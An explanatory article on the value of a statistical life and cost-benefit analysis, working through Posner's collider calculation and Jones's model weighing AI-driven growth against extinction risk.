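# Cost-benefit analysis and the value of a statistical life applied to catastrophic AI risk

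## How economists put a price on a risk of death

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a policy by comparing everything people gain from it with everything they lose, in a common unit, usually money. Presidential orders have required or encouraged US agencies to use it since the early 1980s. Many of the policies they assess save lives, and the agencies value those lives using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. In US policy it is about $10 million.

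More recently, economists and philosophers have applied the same method to artificial intelligence. Some researchers think that very capable AI systems could kill everyone or cause an equally permanent collapse, which the literature calls an existential risk. The same systems might also make people far richer and help them live longer. Several authors have tried to weigh this risk against the benefits in dollars or in years of life, and they reach very different conclusions from similar methods. Most start from the VSL, or the reasoning behind it, which economists developed for much smaller dangers such as car crashes, workplace accidents and air pollution.

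### The basic sum

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Each person has priced only a small reduction in their own risk, without knowing whose life would be saved. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the same calculation with 100,000 people paying $100 each. The agency adds that the result is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

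The $1,000 is each person's willingness to pay, the most they would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. Willingness to accept is the least they would take as compensation for bearing a risk. Economists often treat the two as interchangeable for small risks.

A regulator compares the total with the cost. If a filter on a factory chimney costs $6 million and prevents one death on average, the gain exceeds the cost by $4 million and the filter passes, even if the factory's customers bear the whole cost and live nowhere near the smoke. Under this rule, called the potential compensation test, a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The EPA concedes that the test does not account for who gains and who loses, and says that policymakers will usually need other information as well. The calculation does not use distributional weights, which would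 count a dollar for more when a poorer person gains or loses it.

### The derivation, and where it stops working

Economists derive the VSL from expected utility, the standard model of choice under risk. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. In the model people choose whatever gives them the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Let p be a person's chance of surviving the year and w their wealth. Let u(w) be the utility of living with that wealth, and v(w) the utility of dying and leaving it to others. Expected utility is then

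EU = p · u(w) + (1 − p) · v(w)

Now raise p by a tiny amount and take away just enough money to leave the person no better and no worse off. They gain the rise in p times the gap between living and dying. They lose the money, times what a dollar is worth to them on average across the two outcomes. Setting gain equal to loss gives the rate at which they trade money for survival:

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [p · u′(w) + (1 − p) · v′(w)]

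u′ and v′ are the marginal utility of money, meaning the extra utility from one more dollar, in life and in death respectively. The numerator is in units of utility and the denominator is in utility per dollar, so the VSL is in dollars. Richer people tend to have a higher VSL because they have more to lose by dying and because each dollar they give up matters less to them.

Linnerooth (1979), in *The Value of Human Life*, strips the model down to a "lone bachelor" with no heirs, for whom death has a utility of zero. The formula shrinks to u(w) / [p · u′(w)]. For most people in most years p is very close to 1, and dividing by it changes almost nothing. As p falls towards zero the value rises without limit, because money is of little use to someone who will almost certainly not live to spend it. (Heirs soften this. If the person cares what happens to the money afterwards, v′ is above zero and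 the climb levels off.)

A worked case shows how quickly the simple multiplication fails. Take a person without heirs who has $2 million to spend over a lifetime, and whose utility grows with the logarithm of spending, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Set the scale so that their VSL for tiny risks is $10 million. The model then gives these sums:

| Chance of death | $10 million × the chance | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would take to bear it |
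|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $97,500 | $103,600 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $787,000 | $1.49 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $1.84 million | $295 million |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the columns agree almost to the dollar. At 1 in 100, the simple product is off by 2 to 4 per cent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. At 1 in 10, it overstates what the person would pay to avoid the risk by about a quarter and falls well short of what they would demand to accept it. This matters for AI because many of the calculations involve risks of 1 per cent or more.

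The last two columns differ because wealth limits what a person can pay to avoid a risk but not what they can ask for accepting it. Linnerooth points out that, in the extreme case, no sum fully compensates someone for certain and immediate death, yet a person facing it can offer only what they own. The same model explains why people who would not sell their lives at any price still take slightly dangerous jobs for slightly better pay. Awkwardly, it also implies that an analyst who follows people's own preferences exactly will spend more per expected life saved on those already in great danger, and so will save fewer lives than the same money could.

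### From lost earnings to small risks

Economists used to value a life by the income that death cuts off. They added up a person's expected future earnings and applied a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than present ones. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, an older paper, calls this the "livelihood" measure and reports that almost all evaluations of public health and safety programmes used it. Anyone with a table of wages could compute it. But it values a pensioner with no earnings at nothing, and a badly paid worker at less than a well-paid one of the same age. It also leaves out how much the person at risk wants to stay alive.

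The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the alternative in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He observed that strangers will send money if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but few will give if they hear that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will decline and slightly more patients will die of preventable causes. Government programmes mostly deal with deaths of the second kind, where nobody can identify the victims beforehand. For these, Schelling argued for valuing the small change in each person's own risk by asking the people who face it what they would pay to reduce it. He saw no reason to think that this amount bore any particular relation to their discounted earnings.

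The problem Schelling addressed at that Brookings conference was almost twenty years old. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces it to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the Air Force asked RAND to plan a first strike. RAND's analysts compared over 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers, looking for the most damage within a fixed budget. They recommended sending large numbers of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys, to overwhelm the Soviet defences. Losses would be high, but the analysts had given the crews' lives a weight of zero because they did not know how to quantify them. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began looking for a better way to value the crews' lives.

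Schelling's shift from valuing lives to valuing risks made that number measurable, but people still disagreed about whether to price lives at all. Banzhaf recounts that in 2003 the EPA used a lower VSL for elderly people because they had fewer years left, and a public outcry forced it to back down. Some economists blame the name, which could be changed without altering the arithmetic. Trudy Ann Cameron wants to drop "value of a statistical life" and speak of people's willingness to swap money for "microrisks", and the EPA has proposed "value of mortality risk".

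### Evidence from wages and surveys

Survival has no market price, so economists have to infer one, most often from wages. They compare many workers in many occupations and use statistics to separate the part of the wage associated with the danger of the job from the parts associated with schooling, experience and other factors. If otherwise similar workers earn $1,000 a year more for each additional 1-in-10,000 risk of a fatal accident, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Viscusi (2017), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, describes such labour-market estimates as the principal basis for valuing deaths in US regulation.

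The method's main weakness is that it works only if workers judge the danger of their jobs correctly and can leave for safer ones. Linnerooth singles this out as the most critical assumption. A roofer who underestimates the chance of a fall, or who can't find other work, will accept too small a wage premium, and the economist will mistake that for a low value on life.

The other method is to ask people in a survey what they would pay for a given cut in risk. Surveys can cover any hazard, including those outside work. But people have trouble grasping small probabilities, and they don't have to pay the amounts they give. In one early survey on emergency coronary care, cited by Linnerooth, the answers came to between $28,000 and $43,000 per expected life saved. A wage study from the same period put the figure at around $200,000.

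Later estimates are much higher and still vary widely. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to the agency's guidelines for economists, lists the 26 estimates behind its official figure. In 2022 dollars, they range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The lowest and highest come from wage studies, while the five survey estimates range from $2.69 million to $8.51 million. The agency fits a statistical distribution to all 26 and takes the mean, $10.7 million (the familiar "about $10 million"), with a standard deviation of $7.2 million.

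The studies are also old, all published between 1974 and 1991. The EPA acknowledges that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error and reflect out-of-date preferences. In *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023) reviewed the American research since then and concluded that there is now enough to replace the estimate.

For AI, the more serious problem is that a figure from one kind of danger may not fit another. The EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary, catastrophic, new or controllable. Workplace accidents are fairly voluntary and very familiar, while extinction through AI would be the opposite on nearly every count. According to the agency, studies generally find that voluntariness and control affect what people will pay for safety, but researchers do not agree on the direction or size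 of the effect. It is therefore hard to say whether $10 million is too high or too low for the risk of extinction through AI.

### The figures now in use, and a gap in them

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the value for inflation and for growth in real incomes, reasoning that people pay more for safety as they get richer. Its value for 2022 was $12.5 million, about a sixth more than the EPA's $10.7 million for the same year.

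The EPA tells its analysts to use its central figure whatever the age or income of the people at risk. Some analysts prefer to divide the VSL by the number of years a person can expect to live, which gives a value per year of life and makes the death of a young person count for more. The EPA does not recommend this because the method assumes that every year of life is worth the same, which some studies contradict.

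An agency that has a VSL may choose not to use it. Avoided deaths have long made up most of the dollar-valued benefits of environmental rules, and EPA (2016) put their share above 80 per cent for some rules. In January 2026, the agency stopped assigning dollar values to the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, specks small enough to reach deep into the lungs), announcing the change in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines. EPA (2026) argues that its earlier practice gave the public "a false sense of precision". It says it often published single figures where the science supported only a range, and relied on an average benefit per ton of pollution even though the harm from a ton depends on the local weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby. It adds that as the air gets cleaner, more of the estimated benefit comes from low concentrations,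 where the health effects are least certain. The agency will still count tons of emissions, and says it will return to dollar values once it is "confident enough in the modeling".

The criticism of the per-ton averages is fair, but the usual remedy for false precision is a wider range, and the agency gave no figure for the health benefits. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), the fact sheet for the rule, has a "net benefits" table that lists only costs and avoided costs. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, operators bear $19.4 million in new costs from 2025 to 2032 and save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million. The agency also expects the rule to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, by up to 296 tons a year by 2032, but it adds nothing to the total for this reduction. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving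 impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the agency had put the long-term health benefits of the tighter standards it proposed in 2024 at up to $670 million.

An EPA spokesperson told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that declining to price a health effect is not the same as declining to consider it. The officials who make the decision can still read the pages on asthma and heart disease, but in the cost-benefit sum a missing number has the same effect as a zero, as it did for RAND's bomber crews. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics research institute Resources for the Future, makes this objection, noting that companies' costs will now be the only quantified item. In November 2026 the institute's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* supplied some of the missing numbers for another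 decision, the repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants. It estimates that the health benefits lost through dirtier air are worth more than twice what the EPA expects the repeal to save.

A stricter rule can fail a cost-benefit test even when its health benefits are priced. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports the agency's 2024 figures for tighter limits on toxic emissions from coal plants: $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, against $860 million in costs to companies, which is twice the priced benefits.

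The EPA stopped using dollar values because it doubted its estimates of how many people air pollution kills, despite decades of data on the subject. Nobody has comparable data on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The economists and philosophers who apply cost-benefit analysis to AI still assign it a probability, or try a range, and then ask one of two questions.

Some ask whether people should accept a given risk in exchange for the benefits of AI. This depends on their willingness to accept, since the gain in income or length of life must be at least as large as the compensation they would need. Others take the danger as given and ask how much to spend on reducing it. This depends on willingness to pay, and for small risks the most that should be spent is the reduction in risk times the VSL, added up over everyone it protects. The two measures give the same price for small risks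 but very different prices for large ones. The person in the table would want $295 million to take on an even chance of death but could pay no more than $1.84 million to escape one.

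## Posner's particle accelerator: an early attempt to price human extinction

In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together so that physicists can study the fragments. Some people feared that a collision would create a "strangelet", a lump of unfamiliar matter that would absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it turned the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two teams, one for Brookhaven and one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived and stars rarely explode. From this the teams calculated the largest risk consistent with the observations. *A critical look at risk assessments for global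 catastrophes* (Kent 2003) gives the results for a ten-year run as 1 in 50 million on the CERN team's main assumptions, and anything from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000 on Brookhaven's. These are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero.

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, thought someone should have compared the risk with the benefits. He did so in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), one of the first attempts to put a price on human extinction.

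### Posner's sum

*Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005), a review of Posner's book, sets out his calculation. The collider cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run. Over a ten-year life, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, the total cost comes to $1.7 billion. Posner put the benefits at $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion in all. If the collider is perfectly safe, its net benefit is $400 million.

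To price the danger, Posner assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of a strangelet disaster each year. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, describes this as an interpolation between the two teams' figures. Posner valued each life at $50,000 and counted 12 billion lives, doubling the 6 billion people then alive as a "crude adjustment" for future generations. Extinction would therefore cost $600 trillion, and the expected loss each year is

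1/10,000,000 × 12 billion × $50,000 = $60 million

Over ten years this adds up to about $500 million after discounting, which turns the gain of $400 million into a loss of $100 million. Posner concluded that the collider should close, at least for a time.

The conclusion does not follow even from these figures. Brookhaven had already spent the $600 million on construction by 2004, and closing the machine would not recover it. Each further year of operation offered $250 million in benefits against $130 million in running costs and $60 million in expected loss, a net gain of $60 million. The calculation is an argument against building such a collider, but it is sensitive to the estimate of benefits. As Parson points out, if the benefits are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the project is not worth building even if it carries no risk.

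### Why $50,000 and not $7 million

Posner knew that the usual estimates were far higher, and took $7 million as their average. But they came from rich countries, and from risks much larger than the one he was pricing. He also argued that the price people put on a risk is not proportional to its size. Someone who accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of death for $7,000 would want far more than 167 times as much to play Russian roulette, although the risk is about 167 times as great. Posner reasoned that if the price per unit of risk climbs steeply for large risks, it should fall for tiny ones, until people will bear them for almost nothing. For risks below 1 in a million, he cut the value of a life about a hundredfold. At $50,000 per life, the average person would pay half a cent a year to eliminate a 1-in-10-million risk, compared with 70 cents at $7 million.

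Stone reproduces the formula with which Posner illustrates the idea, where r is the risk and v is the value of avoiding it:

v = r / (1 − r)¹⁰

This formula does not support the cut. At the 1-in-6 risk of Russian roulette, v is about six times r. At 1 in 1,000 it is 1 per cent above r, and at 1 in 10 million the two are practically equal. The price per unit of risk therefore approaches a constant as the risk shrinks, as in the standard derivation of the VSL.

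Parson makes the same objection to Posner's reasoning in general, arguing that in consistent models of choice, the value of a life is roughly constant for all risks below about 1 in 1,000. Wage studies don't cover risks below 1 in a million because the sums involved would be a few dollars at most, and the lack of data isn't evidence that the value falls. People tend to ignore very small risks, but Parson notes that they tend to overestimate those that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, and a strangelet disaster is all three.

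The cut also leads to an odd result elsewhere in the book. For an asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a probability of 1 in 250,000 a year, Posner used $2 million per life, for a total of $3 quadrillion. Losing a quarter of humanity therefore costs five times as much as losing all of it. The value per life also depends on the period chosen. A risk of 1 in 10 million a year adds up to 1 in 250,000 over 40 years, so an analyst who counted the collider's risk over 40 years could justify using $2 million per life there too.

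Posner's approach has some merit, because cost-benefit analysis is supposed to reflect what people want. If they really would not pay a cent for protection, an analyst who uses $7 million is overruling them. But Posner did not think people had weighed these dangers properly. RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005) reports that at a 2005 seminar he attributed part of the neglect to an "imagination cost", meaning that such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously". If people ignore a danger because they can't picture it, their indifference is weak evidence of how much they want to stay alive.

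### "Dead is dead"

The best-known objection to the $50,000 figure came from Johnson (2009), a law professor. *The Black Hole Case* considers how a court should handle a request to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Johnson argues that a life cannot lose value because the chance of losing it is small, since "Dead is dead". If you die from eating a peach that had a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying a lethal germ, you are no less dead than if the odds had been one in three. On this view, people who demand disproportionately little for bearing tiny risks are being irrational, and cost-benefit analysis is attractive partly because it gives some protection from this.

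Taken literally, the principle is too strong, because even perfectly rational people demand more money per unit of risk when the risk is large. But Johnson only needs the price per unit to be constant among small risks, as it is in standard theory.

Johnson therefore goes back to a conventional $5 million per life and, to begin with, leaves out future generations. Putting that value into Posner's sum, with everything else unchanged, gives the right-hand column:

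| | At $50,000 per life | At $5 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Lives counted | 12 billion | 6 billion |
| Loss if everyone dies | $600 trillion | $30 quadrillion |
| Expected loss per year | $60 million | $3 billion |
| Expected loss over ten years, discounted | $500 million | $26 billion |
| Benefits minus ordinary costs | $400 million | $400 million |
| Net result | −$100 million | −$25 billion |

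At Johnson's higher price, the proposed collider fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin instead of a narrow one, and the case for closing the existing machine, which failed at $50,000, easily succeeds. The collider would be worth building at Posner's price if the yearly risk were below about 1 in 12 million, but at Johnson's the risk would have to be below about 1 in 600 million. The CERN team's bound works out at 1 in 500 million a year, which is still slightly too high to justify the project.

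Johnson offers the larger figure to show that the method can produce almost any answer, not as the right one. Posner admitted to having plucked the $250 million in benefits "out of the air", so Johnson substitutes $350 million, lowers the value of a life to $35,000, and finds that the collider yields a net gain of $1.1 billion. (Johnson seems to have forgotten to double the population here. Doing so lowers the gain to about $900 million, which makes the same point.) Valuing each future year of life at $129,000, for 6 billion people over the 5 billion years until the Sun destroys the Earth, raises the cost of extinction to $3.87 septillion, or nearly 4 followed by 24 zeros. Yet American common law awards no damages for death itself, and if everyone died at once there would be no bereaved relatives to compensate, so one could also put the loss at zero. Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis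 is of little help in the case, and would have judges examine instead how new the scientists' theories are, what the scientists stand to gain, and how often their earlier assurances have failed.

### How small is small enough?

In 2000, before Posner's book appeared, the Cambridge physicist Kent examined the collider's risk and asked how unlikely a catastrophe must be for an experiment to go ahead. The CERN team had called its bound of 1 in 50 million "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied that bound by 6 billion people and got up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that anyone averse to risk should consider a gamble with the same expected toll at least as bad. By the same calculation, Posner's assumed probability gives 600 expected deaths a year.

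Kent derived a stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste. Regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below 1 in a million a year, in cases where an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent assumed about five deaths and calculated that an extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year would have the same expected toll. If the Earth can support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, each living for a century, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

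These limits are far stricter than cost-benefit analysis would justify. At $5 million per life, eliminating a 10⁻¹⁵ annual chance of killing everyone now alive is worth $30 a year. The limits are so strict partly because Kent converts a limit on each person's risk into a limit on total deaths. The British limit, as Kent describes it, applies to the people most exposed to a waste site, and a 1-in-10-million risk of extinction exposes each person to a tenth of that limit.

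Kent accepts part of the complaint that such limits ignore the benefits of research. An experiment might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and even a slim chance of that could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. But the judgement about the 120 deaths already allows for the benefits, since people would refuse to authorise the collider knowing what it was for. Brookhaven had also told the public that the risk was negligible, and a cost-benefit argument can show only that a risk is worth taking. Kent is also unpersuaded by the "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, around 1 in a billion a year. Far more than 10,000 people die of natural causes each year, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

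### What it is worth to reduce the risk

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, avoids the dispute over the price of a life by calculating the cost per life-year saved. Matheny considers a $20 billion system to find and deflect asteroids, which would halve a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction over the coming century. The calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with a population of 10 billion, for a total of 16 million billion life-years. Multiplying by the reduction in risk, 1 in 2 million, gives an expected 8 billion life-years saved at $2.50 each, whereas American health programmes commonly spend more than $100,000 per life-year.

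The result depends heavily on counting people who do not yet exist. If humanity has only 1,000 years left, the cost rises to $4,000 per life-year, which is still cheap. If only the roughly 6.5 billion people alive in 2007 count, with perhaps 40 years left each, the cost is about $150,000 per life-year, and the system looks no better than an expensive medical treatment. Newberry later built directly on Matheny's estimate in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, a report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

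### From colliders to AI

Posner also considered intelligent machines, but according to Parson they were among the threats he set aside because they would need decades of scientific progress. The economists who later studied them used Posner's basic method of multiplying a probability by a number of people and a value per life. They also asked the same two questions he did, whether to go ahead, as with the collider, and how much to spend on protection, as with asteroids.

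For asteroids, Posner divided current spending by the loss from a strike to find the probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. With spending of about $4 million a year and a loss of $3 quadrillion, that probability was around 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability of a strike was far higher, at 1 in 250,000, so he concluded that governments should spend more. Parson objects that this calculation leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the outcome. Cost-benefit analyses of AI risk face the same problem, and the effectiveness of AI safety spending is much harder to estimate than that of a telescope.

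The probabilities are also far higher. Posner's $50,000 applied only to risks below 1 in a million, while many authors put the risk from AI at 1 per cent or more. A single safety project might lower that risk by only 1 in 10 million, which revives the dispute over whether to value each life at less when the change in risk is tiny. On the standard theory, a small reduction is no reason to do so. Higher probabilities also make future generations less important to the result, since a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, reports that standard valuation methods support heavy spending on such risks even with no weight on people not yet born.

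## Jones's growth model: when is faster growth worth a chance of extinction?

Posner asked whether a physics experiment was worth a tiny chance of killing everyone. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, asked the same question about AI, where both the benefits and the danger may be far larger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, but that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. His answers for how long society should use it range from 40 years to not at all, depending mostly on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The working paper became a journal article, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

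### The stopping rule

Jones starts with a simple model. Everyone consumes the same amount, c, which begins at today's level, c₀. Society chooses a number of years, T, for which to run the AI. During those years consumption grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ of extinction. If people survive, society then switches the AI off, and consumption stays at the level it has reached forever. To avoid tracking events over time, Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once. Choosing T therefore means choosing a single gamble, with a chance e^(−δT) of surviving to enjoy consumption of c₀e^(gT).

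Let u(c) be the utility of living for a year with consumption c, and let death have a utility of zero. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Now consider one more year of AI. It brings a probability δ of losing u(c), a cost of δ · u(c). It also raises consumption by g · c, and each extra unit is worth the marginal utility u′(c), so the gain is g · c · u′(c). Society should continue while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging that equality gives the stopping rule:

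u(c) / [c · u′(c)] = g / δ

The left-hand side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. As in the derivation of the VSL, dividing u(c) by u′(c) turns utility into money. Dividing again by c turns money into years of consumption. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

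The result doesn't depend on the size of the population or the discount rate. Markus' Academy (2023), a summary of a lecture Jones gave in Princeton's online series, explains that society uses AI until the value of the lives lost outweighs the gain from growth. Everyone who might die would also enjoy the growth, so adding people raises the loss and the gain equally. In Posner's calculation the benefits were fixed, so extra people raised only the loss.

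### Solving it by hand

Jones takes a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 more years to live, which makes each year worth $250,000. This is the division that the EPA advises against. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Because this is less than ten, starting to run the AI is worth the risk.

How soon v reaches ten depends on the curvature of utility, gamma. When gamma is 1, utility is a constant plus the logarithm of consumption, u(c) = ū + log c. Marginal utility is then 1/c, so c · u′(c) equals 1 and v(c) is simply ū + log c. If c counts multiples of today's consumption, log c starts at zero and the constant ū must be 6. The rule becomes

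6 + log c = 10, so log c = 4 and c = e⁴ ≈ 54.6

At 10 per cent growth, consumption takes 40 years to rise that far. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

When gamma is 2, utility is ū − 1/c and marginal utility is 1/c², which makes v(c) equal to ūc − 1. For v to be 6 today, ū must be 7. The rule becomes

7c − 1 = 10, so c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57

Consumption reaches that level in 4.5 years, with a 4.4 per cent chance of extinction. Both solutions match the ones Jones reports:

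| Gamma | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, growth divided by risk is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of gamma. The cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", and nobody knows whether the true risk is above or below the cutoff.

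The result also depends on the starting value of 6. If we use the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million for the value of a statistical life and keep consumption at $40,000, a year of life is worth 8.9 years of consumption. Under log utility, society would then run the AI for only 11 years and accept an 11 per cent chance of extinction.

### Why curvature matters so much

Log utility has no upper limit, and a 55-fold rise in consumption raises it from 6 to 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 has an expected value of 6.7, which is higher than a certain 6.

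With gamma at 2, utility also starts at 6 but is bounded, meaning it can never reach 7 even with infinite consumption. A 55-fold rise in consumption takes it only to 6.98, and a two-thirds chance of that is worth 4.7, much less than people have already. Only a small, early gamble is worth taking. Raising consumption by 57 per cent lifts utility to 6.36, and a 96 per cent chance of that is worth 6.08, slightly more than the original 6. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones gives the intuition that people who already live well have little use for a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own.

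Greater curvature in the utility function also limits the total risk that society should accept if AI turns out to be safer. Under log utility, a lower yearly risk raises the total risk, because society runs the AI for much longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, society should run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 per cent. With gamma at 2, the total never exceeds 5.4 per cent, whatever the growth rate or the yearly risk.

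Many economists regard log utility as too tolerant of risk. In the LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) puts the measured value of gamma at around 1.5. At that value, the stopping rule is to run AI for eight years, which raises consumption to 2.25 times today's level and carries an 8 per cent chance of extinction.

People with different incomes would disagree even if they all had the same gamma. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would run the AI for 11 years at a total risk of 11 per cent. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, and would never run it.

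People who would choose different levels of AI risk would all share the same fate. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Jones's institute at Stanford, argues that poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to gamble on AI, and that the entrepreneurs who build it may be more tolerant of risk than the people they expose to it.

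### Infinite growth and longer lives

Jones's fuller model replaces the choice of running time with a single decision: adopt AI permanently or never. Adoption carries a one-off chance of killing everyone, and Jones calculates the highest chance worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, growth rises either to 10 per cent or to infinity at once, an extreme version of what technologists call a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average. The cut-offs are:

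| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite growth, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The row for a gamma of 2 is easy to check by hand. Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births, and adds the 1 per cent death rate, for a combined rate of 2 per cent. The welfare of a society whose consumption grows at rate g is then

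7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

Without AI, g is 2 per cent and welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10 per cent raises welfare to 341.7. Society should then accept a risk of extinction of up to 4.9 per cent, the point at which the chance of survival times 341.7 equals 325. Because utility has a ceiling, even infinite growth, which removes the second term, raises welfare only to 350 and the cut-off only to 7.1 per cent.

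Under log utility there is no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists often assume a gamma above 1 instead. But the height of the ceiling is uncertain. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a doubt about it from the economist Philip Trammell. Unlimited wealth would buy a better life today than it would have 1,000 years ago, because people have since invented new medicines, foods and machines. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cut-off for infinite growth would rise from 7 per cent to 19 per cent.

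Longer lives raise the cut-off far more than faster growth does. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and welfare with 10 per cent growth rises to 458, which gives the cut-off of 29 per cent. If AI halved the death rate without raising growth, the cut-off would still be 26 per cent.

The reason is that the gain comes in the same unit as the loss. Extra consumption has to pass through a utility function that flattens as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as the year that extinction would take away. At a combined rate of 2 per cent, a person can expect 50 discounted years of life. At 1.5 per cent the figure is 66.7, a third more. A one-in-four chance of losing 66.7 years leaves an average of 50, exactly the starting point. Houlden uses the same reasoning to explain why the cut-offs settle near 25 per cent as gamma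 rises. In the words of Markus' Academy, society is now trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. (Nick Bostrom later built a case about the timing of AI on the prospect of longer lives.)

This result depends on the assumption that only AI would lower the death rate. In Jones's world without AI, incomes grow forever but the death rate stays at 1 per cent. If ordinary medicine alone would have lowered it to 0.75 per cent, the cut-off for a gamma of 2 falls from 29 per cent to 18 per cent.

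The model also assumes that people regard extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Each person faces the same risk of death from a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as from an epidemic that kills 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the cut-offs.

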